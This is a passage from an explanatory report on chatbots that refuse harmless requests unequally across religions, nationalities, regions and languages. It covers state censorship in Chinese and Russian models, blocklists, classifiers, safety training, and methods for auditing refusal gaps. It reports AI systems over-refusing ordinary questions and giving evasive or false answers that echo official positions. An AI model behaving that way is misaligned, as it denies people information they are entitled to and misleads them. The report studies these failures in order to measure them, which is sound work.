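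The Oversight Board acknowledges several limits to its study. The study used only a few prompts, all in English, and models change often. The researchers tested the models through Google's and Microsoft's developer services with the optional safety filters turned off, so the results don't describe what people see in a chatbot app. They also told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, which may have reduced refusals. The Board doesn't claim to know whether training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions caused the gap.

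These refusals protect rulers, unlike Llama 3.1's refusals about North Korean lodgers and coworkers in the test by Kashif and colleagues. Refusals that protect rulers may limit free speech, but whether they are also unfair to a group is a separate question.

### When the state gives the order

Unlike Google, which could remove its guardrails whenever it liked, Chinese companies can't remove theirs on politically sensitive content. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". They also prohibit content that incites separatism, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release, and the internet regulator can penalise them afterwards.

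In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four models from Chinese developers and five from American ones. The questions covered events that China had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects whose Chinese-language Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. Each model went through the questions 100 times in random order.

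BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3%. Apart from DeepSeek, which Pan and Xu tested in 2025, the Chinese models dated from 2023, so their rates may be a poor guide to current versions.

Chinese models might refuse more than American ones for reasons other than government orders. For example, decades of censorship have removed many events from the Chinese internet, so the models may have had little to learn from. If that were the whole explanation, Chinese models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English, where more of the information is available. Pan and Xu did find more refusals in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. An English speaker who uses a Chinese model can therefore still expect most of its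 refusals.

Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics, which people in China can discuss publicly to some extent. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these topics. That counts against the idea that Chinese models refuse more because of weaker technology or different customers, which would presumably affect all topics. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect. This fits the idea that the rules matter, but ChatGLM came out of academic research, which could also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu say their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

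*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found no sign that DeepSeek refuses unusually often in general. The study tested several models on Wikipedia material between July and September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of it in English and 2.7% in Chinese, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. So DeepSeek's high refusal rate in Pan and Xu's study probably has to do with the political questions they chose.

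China claims Taiwan and rules Tibet and Xinjiang, two regions with large ethnic minorities. Pan and Xu included questions about Taiwan and about ethnic minorities, but the refusal rates above are averages over all 145 questions, so they don't show how often a model avoids any one of these places. Pan and Xu expect Chinese models to be less likely to censor such subjects than, for example, the names of dissidents. The government publicises its own position on these subjects and censors only other views, so a chatbot can comply by repeating the official position. A user who asks about Xinjiang may get a fluent answer that leaves out the accusations against the government, and that answer would not be counted as a refusal.

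Pan and Xu found several ways models avoided a subject without refusing. One Chinese model described internet censorship as the government managing the internet "in accordance with the law", and didn't mention the system that blocks foreign websites. Another identified Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes, but they leave users as badly informed as a refusal would, and users are less likely to realize it.

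### Russia and the language of the question

It is harder to tell what the state has ordered in Russia. In 2024 a Russian official named Fadeyev complained that the country's own chatbots hesitated to answer questions about the Donetsk and Luhansk regions of Ukraine and the massacre of civilians in Bucha. He said ChatGPT did answer and gave both sides' opinions (The Moscow Times, 2024). Since an official found the Russian chatbots too evasive, they may have been avoiding more than the government wanted, perhaps because their developers weren't sure what it would tolerate.

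Russian chatbots may also treat Russian speakers and foreigners differently. An article in the Kyiv Independent reports how six AI models answered questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian about seven well-documented facts of the war in Ukraine, such as who started it. Alice, the assistant of the Russian company Yandex, refused 86% of the questions in English. In Russian, 86% of its answers supported the Kremlin's claims. With seven questions, 86% is probably just six of them, so the exact figure means little, but the difference between the two languages is large. Someone who tested Alice only in English would conclude that it avoided the war.

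Google's Bard, by contrast, refused mainly when questions were in Russian. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) compared how Bard, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat handled political questions about Russia, to find out whether the chatbots' safeguards were helping to censor information that the Russian government considers harmful. Bard often refused Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin, according to Best of AI, a site that summarises AI news.

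Bard's refusals to answer questions about Putin in Russian aren't evidence that the Kremlin asked for them, even though they would suit it. Google kept Bard's block on questions about Gaza in French, German and Dutch after lifting it in English, and there is no reason to think that European governments were behind that. A company may be more cautious in languages where it has tested its chatbot less. Whatever the cause, the refusals about Putin most affected Russian speakers. They were disadvantaged by the language they used rather than the group or place they mentioned, since Bard would answer the same question in another language.

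When a model doesn't refuse, language can still change the content of its answer. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) compared models' political answers across 112 languages and found differences that may come from wartime propaganda in the training text. English-only studies, including the Oversight Board's, can't detect differences between languages in either refusals or content.

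## Why does naming a group or a place set off a refusal?

A chatbot may refuse a message about Islam or Gaza because a filter detected a word or subject in it, or because the model learned in training to treat such messages as risky. Researchers have observed all of these causes in systems whose inner workings they could examine. Linking a particular refusal by a commercial chatbot to any of them usually takes some guesswork.

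### Blocklists

Zo certainly used a blocklist, and Bard probably did during the war in Gaza. Staff can add a word to a blocklist in minutes. The harm from blocking a word depends on how many of the messages containing it are harmless. Suppose users send a chatbot 10,000 messages that name Islam, and 200 of them are hostile. The company can either put "Islam" on a blocklist or use a trained classifier that catches 80% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. All figures in this example are invented.

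| | Blocklist | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile messages blocked | 200 | 160 |
| Hostile messages let through | 0 | 40 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 9,800 | 294 |
| Over-refusal rate | 100% | 3% |

The blocklist stops 40 more hostile messages than the classifier, but it also blocks 9,506 more harmless ones, or about 238 for each extra hostile message stopped. Even the classifier blocks more harmless messages than hostile ones, because harmless messages are so much more common.

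The blocklist also stops every hostile message only if trolls write the word normally, and trolls learned to avoid Zo's triggers. If half of them disguised the word, the blocklist would stop only 100 hostile messages and still block all 9,800 harmless ones.

If the company's blocklist includes "Islam" but not "Methodism", the chatbot refuses every harmless message that names Islam and none that names only Methodism. A classifier can also treat groups unequally. If it wrongly flagged 3% of harmless messages about Islam and 1% of those about Methodism, Muslims writing harmless messages about their own religion would be flagged three times as often as Methodists writing about theirs.

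### Topic classifiers

A topic classifier can recognise a conversation about religion even if it contains none of the words on a list. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, explain how they built one at Facebook's AI research laboratory:

1. They chose subjects for the chatbot to avoid, namely politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships. They picked these because they were sensitive and because training data was available.
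2. They gathered lists of Reddit forums devoted to each subject.
3. They labelled each discussion with the subject of its forum, and labelled discussions from all other forums "safe".
4. They trained a language model to predict the label from the text of the discussion.
5. They tested it on 131 conversations in which paid workers discussed an assigned subject. They needed this check because the forum labels were rough, as people in a religious forum sometimes talk about other things.
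6. They attached the classifier to a chatbot. If it flagged either the user's message or the chatbot's own reply, the chatbot offered to talk about something else, picked at random from 1,087 safe topics.

In the test, the classifier recognised 87% of the messages about religion, and 88% of the messages it labelled as religious really were.

Xu and colleagues reasoned that any opinion on a controversial subject can upset people who disagree, that bad medical advice can be dangerous, and that chatbots couldn't handle such conversations delicately. They didn't think that messages about religion were abusive. The topic classifier did make their chatbot safer. When people tried to provoke it into saying something offensive, human judges found 73% of its replies acceptable, compared with 55% without any filter.

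But a safety classifier trained to spot offensive language rather than sensitive subjects raised the figure to 87% by itself. A better version, trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots, reached 94.4%. Adding the topic classifier to that version raised the figure to 96.6%, a gain of about four replies in a test of 180.

This extra caution made the chatbot less appealing to users. In ordinary conversation, the chatbot changed the subject in 8% of its replies with the topic classifier and 2.6% with the first safety classifier. When Xu and colleagues asked people which chatbot they would prefer for a long conversation, 63% chose the one without any filter over the one with the topic classifier. The researchers therefore preferred the safety classifier for public chatbots. The safety classifier had flagged only about 10% of the test messages on sensitive subjects as offensive,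 so most of the messages the topic classifier turned away were probably harmless.

A classifier for religion in general may not treat all religions alike. Xu and colleagues give a single accuracy figure for religion, which could hide differences between faiths. Their "safe" examples came from every forum not on their lists, and people on an American site probably mention church there more often than mosque, for example when discussing weddings or weekend plans. If so, the classifier would have learned to treat "mosque" as a stronger sign of religion than "church". Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would produce the kind of difference Quartz found when Zo accepted a mention of church and rejected one of a bar mitzvah.

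### Identity words as signs of abuse

Safety classifiers have a better-documented problem with group names. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) describe a classifier at Jigsaw, a sister company of Google. They trained it on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not. Early versions of the classifier gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man".

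The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The training data contained too few harmless uses for the classifier to learn that the word itself was not a sign of abuse. To test this explanation, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the affected words. The classifier then became slightly better at separating hostile sentences about groups from harmless ones. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help, so the missing harmless examples were probably at least part of the cause.

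The imbalance was smaller for religion. "Muslim" appeared in 0.2% of toxic comments and 0.1% of all comments, and "Islam" in 0.10% and 0.08%. "Atheist" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than overall. About one in ten comments in the researchers' test sample was toxic. If the training data was similar, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with roughly a fifth for "Muslim" and an eighth for "Islam". A classifier that flagged every comment containing the word would usually have been right for "gay" but wrong for "Muslim". A classifier trained on this data may still have learned to raise a comment's toxicity score a little for mentioning Muslims. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), which Dixon co-wrote, names both "muslim" and "gay" among the words that toxicity models wrongly associate with abuse.

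Later audits found similar problems in commercial moderation services, which companies can use to screen messages. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) found that all the services it tested tended to flag too much speech about people of colour and LGBTQ+ people. Most also failed to reliably catch hate speech against disabled, Asian and Latino people.

These results matter for chatbots because OpenAI's moderation service is ChatGPT's hate speech filter, according to *Lost in Moderation* (2025). But the same paper reports that earlier studies reached different conclusions about Perspective API, Jigsaw's moderation service. One found that it was occasionally too strict about particular groups but not systematically biased, while another found that it systematically flagged too much speech from LGBTQ+ communities. Blaming ChatGPT's refusals to joke about Muslims on a filter of this kind would be premature.

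### Word filters on training text

Developers have also used blocklists to filter the text that models learn from. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a huge collection of web pages used to train language models. C4's creators had dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, originally drawn up to stop a search engine from suggesting them.

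Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the dropped pages by subject. Only 31% fell into mainly sexual groups. Others were about medicine, law, politics or religion. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be dropped than those that mentioned racial or ethnic groups. In a sample of dropped pages that mentioned "gay", 36% were inoffensive or not sexual, and some discussed same-sex marriage.

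The filter also seems to have removed writing by minorities at a higher rate, judging by dialect. It dropped 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6% of pages in English associated with white Americans. A statistical model assigned the dialects, so the figures describe styles of writing, not the identities of individual writers.

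Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such text to work less well for people in these groups and on text about them. A model trained on fewer ordinary pages about gay people might also be more likely to treat a question about them as sexual and refuse it. This is a guess, because the filter removed hateful pages as well as harmless ones, and the study didn't test refusals.

The text that remained could also have taught models to associate some groups with bad things. Dodge and colleagues tested a model trained partly on C4 with questions that made it choose between two ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. It favoured Jewish people 67% of the time and Arabs 37% of the time. In C4 itself, 73% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 66% for "Arab". Dodge and colleagues don't claim that the text caused the model's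 bias. If it did, later safety training might well make the model more careful about Arabs in particular, but that is also untested.

### Safety training

Many refusals happen without a filter. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the models can learn to react to wording that harmful and harmless requests share. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The request looks a little like one about killing an animal.

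Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, showed how training can cause this. They started with a version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little, and trained it to refuse a set of harmful requests. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each request to remove the harm and keep everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely.

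The training raised the model's refusal rate on the harmless versions from 3.6% to 100%. The trained model also refused 96% of much looser paraphrases, such as a question about safely getting documents from an office. This is an extreme case, because real developers don't train models only on refusals. But when Xue and colleagues also trained the model to answer harmless requests, it still refused 71% of the harmless versions.

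The same thing could happen with religions and nationalities, though the experiment did not test them. If a model learns to refuse many requests to insult Muslims and sees few harmless requests about them, it may learn to refuse requests that contain the word "Muslims" even when they don't ask for an insult.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examines a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 and that developers have used to train more than 200 models. In one part, people ask a model for help. In the other, they try to provoke harmful replies and mark which of two replies is less harmful. The words "American", "old" and "young" are relatively more common in the first part, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are relatively more common in the second.

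The researchers trained three small, older models on the dataset, then trained them again without any sample whose prompt contained one of 50 identity words. The table shows the share of harmless and harmful test prompts the models refused.

| Model | Harmless, full dataset | Harmless, identity words removed | Harmful, full dataset | Harmful, identity words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34% | 23% | 61% | 49% |
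| OPT | 26% | 21% | 63% | 59% |
| Pythia | 16% | 17% | 44% | 39% |

Removing the samples reduced over-refusal in GPT-2 and OPT. Both models also refused fewer harmful prompts, so part of the reduction may come from a general drop in refusals. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because refusals of harmless prompts fell by a larger proportion in both models. Pythia didn't improve on the harmless prompts at all. The experiment gives some support to the idea that models learn to associate identity words with harm, but the effect may depend on the model.

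The dataset also had a more basic flaw. Chehbouni and colleagues read roughly 4,200 of the replies that people had marked as less harmful, and found that many were harmless only because the model had failed to understand or had written nonsense. A model trained on these replies can learn that "sorry, I don't understand" is a good answer to a difficult subject. That answer would look like a deflection to a user who had asked about being Muslim.

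Stock phrases in refusals may add to the problem. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated the sentence that declines a request from the explanation that follows, and found that training on the declining sentence contributed significantly to false refusals. Other formulaic openings could also make models more sensitive to superficial cues.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (November 2026) provide the most recent evidence on single words in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They took harmless prompts that models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that didn't seem to matter changed the rate by at most 2 points. Other language models, rather than people, checked that the synonyms kept the meaning, so some replacements may have changed what the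 prompt asked for.

Adding a word could also cause refusals. Zhang and colleagues took ten words that a model reacted strongly to and added one of them to the end of harmless prompts the model almost never refused. The refusal rate rose 37 points more than with neutral words. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have misunderstood the prompt rather than simply reacted to a forbidden word.

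The models reacted most strongly to sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes, so the study is better evidence that wording matters in general than that the word "Muslim" matters. It covered eight fairly small models, and Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown that safety training is the cause.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude from cases such as Llama-3-8B's reply to the message about Jewish pride that an identity word alone can trigger a refusal. This is plausible, but paired prompts would test it better. The two researchers also found that refusal rates varied less within a family of models than between families, which suggests that each developer's training matters more than a model's size. But they tested so few generations of each family that this pattern could be due to chance.

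*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on rewriting hateful text politely. Mistaken refusals were disproportionately common when the text mentioned nationality or religion. The text's overall toxicity seemed to matter more than swear words. Since some groups may attract nastier insults than others, the results can't fully separate a reaction to the group's name from a reaction to the abuse.

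Training can also give a model many harmless examples about a region. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of models made mainly for Arabic speakers, describes training on 1.37 million questions and answers about the 22 countries of the Arab League, on subjects that include politics and religion. The developers filtered out answers that were refusals. A model given this training alongside safety training might learn to refuse particular questions about a country instead of avoiding the country altogether.

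### Wars, elections and outside pressure

Companies sometimes restrict a subject during a war or an election. A filter suits this because staff can change it quickly without retraining the model. Xu and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that sensitive subjects change with world events, and that developers could update a topic classifier to keep up.

Google openly restricted Bard on the war in Gaza and Gemini on elections. Gemini answered only 2% of the election questions in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025). ChatGPT restricted little, but some of its answers were wrong, such as its claim that no European Union member state makes voting in European elections compulsory. Belgium and several others do. Google had reason to worry about wrong answers, but a filter that blocks 98% of questions also blocks many that a chatbot could answer correctly.

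Google's motives are less certain. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* speculates that years of criticism over its search results made the company especially careful. A company's concern for its reputation could explain a lot of avoidance. If a chatbot says something false or offensive about a war, screenshots spread and the company has to apologise, as Microsoft did after Tay. A refusal mostly hurts the user. It can also embarrass the company, as Bard's refusals did, but executives probably worry about that less.

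Filters on events easily become unequal across regions because wars and elections happen in particular places. A company that adds filters one crisis at a time will end up restricting the places it worried about most. A rule that covers every election avoids this but blocks more questions.

Legal pressure is best documented in China, where the rules are public. The evidence is weaker elsewhere, because a model that cites a law, as Gemini 3 Pro did with Thailand's, may be repeating an explanation from its training text even if no one at the company decided to apply that law.

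### Why outsiders can rarely identify the cause

A stock reply can come from a separate filter or from the model's own training. Xu and colleagues used a safety classifier to find offensive exchanges in the training data, replaced the replies with an offer to change the subject, and trained the model on the result. In separate tests, the retrained model, which had no filter, and a chatbot with one asked in the same words whether the user wanted to talk about something else. The retrained model suggested Piccadilly Circus, and the other chatbot suggested Cheetos.

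Sensitivity to one word doesn't prove that a company uses a blocklist either. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested behaved differently when a single word changed, and the cause was inside the models. Gemini's refusal to say where Gaza is could therefore have come from its training.

Errors in one mechanism can also carry over to another. If the classifier that Xu and colleagues used to select training examples had wrongly treated "Muslim" as offensive, the model would have learned to change the subject when someone mentioned being Muslim, and it would have kept doing so after the classifier was removed.

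Outsiders can be fairly sure what caused a refusal when they can download the model and run it without a company's filters. If it still refuses, the refusal comes from the model. They can't do this with Gemini or ChatGPT, so they have to guess the cause from how replies change when they reword a request. The companies could check which part of the system stopped a message, but they seldom publish this information.

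## How is unequal refusal measured?

To find out whether a chatbot refuses unequally, researchers send it matching requests about different groups and count the refusals. The result depends heavily on which requests they send, how they recognise a refusal and what they do with refusals afterwards. A full audit has five steps:

1. Write paired prompts, usually by filling a blank in the same request with each group in turn.
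2. Separate the harmless prompts from the hostile ones.
3. Send each prompt several times.
4. Label each reply as an answer, a partial refusal or a refusal.
5. Compare the groups' refusal rates and work out how much of the difference could be due to chance.

### Writing the prompts

Khorramrouz and Levy wrote 800 templates and filled each one with the names of 41 groups in turn, producing 32,800 prompts. They favoured short requests because long ones often contained details that fitted only one group. To check whether the models were reacting to the wording, they also compared "Jews" with "Jewish people" and found no significant difference.

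A template can still mean different things for different groups. Asking why people say a group controls the banks repeats an old slander if the group is Jews, but makes little sense if it is Methodists. Names cause a similar problem because they can suggest age, class or nationality as well as religion. If a chatbot refuses a request about Mohammed but answers the same one about John, religion may be only part of the reason.

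The prompts also have to be difficult enough to produce some refusals. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) tested 30 requests for career advice with each of eight identity groups, and the models refused none of them. The models therefore showed no unequal refusal on these requests, but they might respond very differently to questions about religion or war.

A model's refusal rate on harmless prompts varies a lot depending on which collection of prompts is used. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused 2.8% of sentence openings taken from Wikipedia and 4.2% of the safe prompts in *XSTest* (2023), a test suite that matches safe requests with similar unsafe ones. It refused 11.1% of harmless requests written to look unsafe, and 17.1% of the harmless prompts in a collection about groups often targeted by hate speech. A single over-refusal rate therefore means little unless the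 researchers specify the prompts.

Results can also depend on the kind of task. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on four kinds of task about Christian and Muslim men and women, and counted how often its replies contained stereotyped words. An auditor using a 5% threshold would have flagged the model for all four groups when it continued a story, and for none of them when it wrote a personnel memo. The model almost never refused, so the experiment concerns stereotypes, but refusal rates could easily vary by task too.

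Changing the language of a prompt can also change how often a model refuses. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to complete neutral sentences about social groups in English and Swahili. The model refused 169 of the prompts in English and none in Swahili.

All these tests vary the group that the prompt mentions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) instead varied the user's own group, and gave two models 2,219 sentence openings to respond to. In some versions the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others he didn't introduce himself, but wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard American English. The models were more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black, but almost never refused when he wrote in dialect. Results from an audit that signals the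 user's group in only one of these ways might therefore not hold for the other.

### Separating harmless requests from hostile ones

A chatbot should refuse some requests, so a high refusal rate for one group isn't necessarily unfair. The over-refusal rate avoids this problem by counting only harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas write it as a probability, where the vertical bar means "given that":

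$$\text{Over-refusal rate} = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmless})$$

With true paired prompts, every group gets the same mixture of harmless and hostile requests. Many studies instead use existing collections, in which the prompts about one group may be more hostile than those about another. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this with a toxicity-adjusted refusal rate. For a group C, it is:

$$P_{\text{adj}}(\text{refusal} \mid C) = P(\text{refusal} \mid C, \text{harmless})\,P(\text{harmless}) + P(\text{refusal} \mid C, \text{hostile})\,P(\text{hostile})$$

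The last term in each product is the share of harmless prompts, or of hostile prompts, in the whole collection, not just among those about group C. The formula therefore estimates how often the model would refuse prompts about group C if the same share of them were hostile as in the whole collection.

Suppose a model treats two groups identically, refusing 10% of harmless prompts and 80% of hostile prompts about each. The collection contains the same number of prompts about each group, but more of the prompts about group A are hostile.

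| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 10% | 10% |
| Hostile prompts refused | 80% | 80% |
| Share of prompts that are hostile | 70% | 30% |
| Raw refusal rate | 59% | 31% |
| Adjusted rate, with 50% hostile | 45% | 45% |

Suppose a model refuses 80% of hostile prompts and 10% of other prompts, regardless of which group they mention. If 70% of the collected prompts about group A are hostile, its raw refusal rate is 59% (70% of 80% plus 30% of 10%). If 30% of those about group B are hostile, its rate is 31% (30% of 80% plus 70% of 10%). Group A's rate is almost twice as high only because more of the prompts collected about it are hostile. If half the prompts about each group were hostile, both rates would be 45%.

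Al Hasan and Biswas define the toxicity-adjusted refusal gap as a group's raw refusal rate minus its adjusted rate. Here it is 14 percentage points for group A and minus 14 for group B. Despite its name, the gap measures how far the mix of prompts has distorted a group's raw rate, not unfairness. In Al Hasan and Biswas's data the distortion was much smaller, at most 1.16 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model.

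Equal adjusted rates don't guarantee equal treatment either. If the model refused 20% of harmless and 70% of hostile prompts about group A, its adjusted rate would still be 45%. But it would refuse harmless requests about group A twice as often as those about group B, and comply with hostile ones more often. Researchers should report the harmless and hostile rates separately, and use the adjusted rate only to check whether the raw rates are misleading.

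These measurements rely on the prompts being labelled correctly. If a toxicity classifier has learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse, it may label harmless prompts about gay people as hostile. A chatbot that refuses those prompts would then appear to be behaving well.

### Repeating the runs

A chatbot can refuse a request once and answer it the next time, because most models choose their words partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models, 20 times each, with four temperatures and five random starting points. Depending on the model, the label for the reply changed between runs for 18% to 28% of the prompts, for example from a refusal to a partial refusal.

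For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run gave the same label as the full set of runs 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% with the temperature at zero, which removes most of the randomness, and 90.3% at the highest temperature. Larsen recommends one run at zero, three at a low temperature, more at higher ones, and ten when combining several temperatures. Testing only at zero takes fewer runs, but the results may not describe a chatbot that its company runs at a higher temperature.

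The models were least consistent when it was unclear whether a request was harmful, particularly with requests for copyrighted text. They were very consistent on requests about self-harm. Larsen didn't test harmless prompts, but a request for a gentle joke about a religion is probably more like the copyright requests than the self-harm ones.

Running each prompt only once is less of a problem when a study compares averages over many prompts. Khorramrouz and Levy ran each prompt once, but they had 800 templates for every group, so chance refusals of individual prompts would mostly cancel out.

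Repeating prompts can't make up for having too few of them. A researcher who sends ten prompts a hundred times each will know very accurately how the chatbot handles those ten, but very little about how it handles other requests on the same subject. NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on similar questions in general. The two need different estimates of uncertainty, and evaluators often don't say which they mean.

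### Labelling the replies

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three ways to recognise refusals automatically. Researchers can search for key phrases such as "I cannot", use a classifier trained to detect refusals, or ask a general language model to judge each reply. They can also identify refusals by reading the replies.

Human coders usually agree. For *XSTest*, they sorted replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, and agreed on 94% to 98% of them, depending on the model. They needed rules for difficult cases. For example, if a user asks how to smash a piñata and the chatbot suggests decorating it instead, *XSTest* counts the reply as a full refusal. In this report, such a reply is a deflection, and a study that didn't count deflections would miss it.

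Searching replies for key phrases is a quick way to detect refusals, but its accuracy varies. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared several methods on 200 replies from 32 models to questions related to biological risks. A list of 31 phrases missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. A trained judge matched the human labels 90% of the time, about as often as the two human coders agreed with each other.

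Phrase lists did better on replies to *XSTest* prompts in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where they matched the human label 90.0% of the time, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier. But these figures include only the replies on which the human coders agreed, which were presumably easier to classify. A phrase list that works for one model and subject may work badly for another.

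Judging models can follow more detailed rules. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same instructions as their human coders, along with 25 examples. Its labels of full, partial or non-compliance matched the human labels on 95 of 100 replies.

Partial refusals are much harder to label than full ones. Khorramrouz and Levy first used key phrases to pick out the obvious refusals, about 72% of all replies, and then had the tested models classify the rest. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which combines the share of a category's cases that the method finds with the share of its labels for that category that are correct. The score was 98% for refusals, but only 56% for partial refusals and 54% for compliance. The models often mistook ordinary answers for partial refusals. The study's group differences are therefore more reliable for full refusals than for partial ones.

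The choice of judge can also affect a result. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge whether 141 chatbot replies were safe. The choice of judge was the largest source of uncertainty in the average score, while the wording of the instructions made almost no difference. In this test and another on political text, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the error bars should have been two to three times as wide. Adding more replies doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of judge, because the same judge scores them all.

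The problem is probably smaller for refusals, which are easier to recognise than unsafe answers. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different companies, and the over-refusal rates they produced had a correlation of 0.99. For harmful compliance, where a model follows a hostile prompt, the correlation was only 0.36.

Their human check is harder to interpret. One of the researchers looked at 50 replies on which the judges had disagreed, and reportedly sided with one judge 47 times and the other 41 times. If the judges disagreed on every reply, the researcher could have agreed with at most one of them each time, so the two counts can't add up to more than 50.

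A labelling method that is highly accurate overall can still distort a comparison between groups. Missing one refusal in ten for every group makes the measured gap slightly smaller than the real one. But if the method misses refusals mainly for one group, it can hide a gap or create one, so human coders should check a sample of replies about each group.

### Comparing the rates

Researchers can compare two groups' refusal rates by subtracting one from the other to get a gap, or by dividing one by the other to get a ratio. If a chatbot refuses 2% of harmless requests about Muslims and 1% of those about Christians, the ratio is 2 but the gap is only one percentage point. If it refuses 60% and 50%, the ratio is only 1.2 but the gap is ten points, and many more people lose an answer. A ratio alone can make rare refusals seem like a large problem, and a gap alone can hide that one group gets most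 of the refusals. The simplest solution is to report both, along with the two rates.

Paired prompts make it easier to tell whether a difference is due to chance. Suppose a model gets 200 pairs of harmless prompts, each with one prompt about group A and one about group B, and refuses 30 of the prompts about A and 20 of those about B. Only the pairs in which it refuses one prompt and answers the other count, because the rest can't show a preference.

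If the model refused both prompts in 18 pairs, it refused only A in 12 pairs and only B in 2. With no real difference between the groups, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.3% of the time. If it refused both in only 5 pairs, the split would be 25 to 15, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The refusal rates are 15% and 10% in both cases, but the evidence of a difference is much stronger in the first. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study publishes only the two rates.

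*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models in a similar way, by calculating the difference between their scores on each question. It also gives formulas for calculating error bars when questions are related. Five runs of one prompt, or five rewordings of it, provide less information than five unrelated prompts, so treating them as independent makes a result look more certain than it is.

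Testing many groups also produces some differences by chance. With 41 groups, there are 820 pairs to compare. Even if a model treated every group alike, a test that is wrong 5% of the time would produce about 41 false differences on average. A researcher who finds one surprising pair should therefore test it again with new prompts.

### Groups within groups

A chatbot can have the same average refusal rate for every religion and for every region and still refuse far more requests about some combinations of the two. The invented table below shows over-refusal rates for two religions in two regions, with the same number of harmless prompts about each combination.

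| | Northern region | Southern region | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion X | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Religion Y | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Average | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The chatbot refuses harmless requests about northern followers of X nine times as often as those about southern followers, but an audit that compared only religions or only regions would find no difference.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, call this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing voting districts to favour one side. Their example is a program that accepts only black men and white women. It accepts half of each gender and half of each race, so it looks fair until someone checks race and gender together.

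They propose a definition of fairness that covers subgroups. One version of it concerns false positives, which for a chatbot means harmless requests that it refuses. For every subgroup g, it requires:

$$\alpha(g) \times \beta(g) \leq \gamma$$

Here α(g) is the share of all requests that are harmless and about the subgroup, and β(g) is the absolute difference between the subgroup's over-refusal rate and the overall rate. The auditor chooses the limit γ. In the table, each combination makes up a quarter of the requests and differs from the overall rate by 8 percentage points, so the result is 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02, and the chatbot fails if γ is 0.01.

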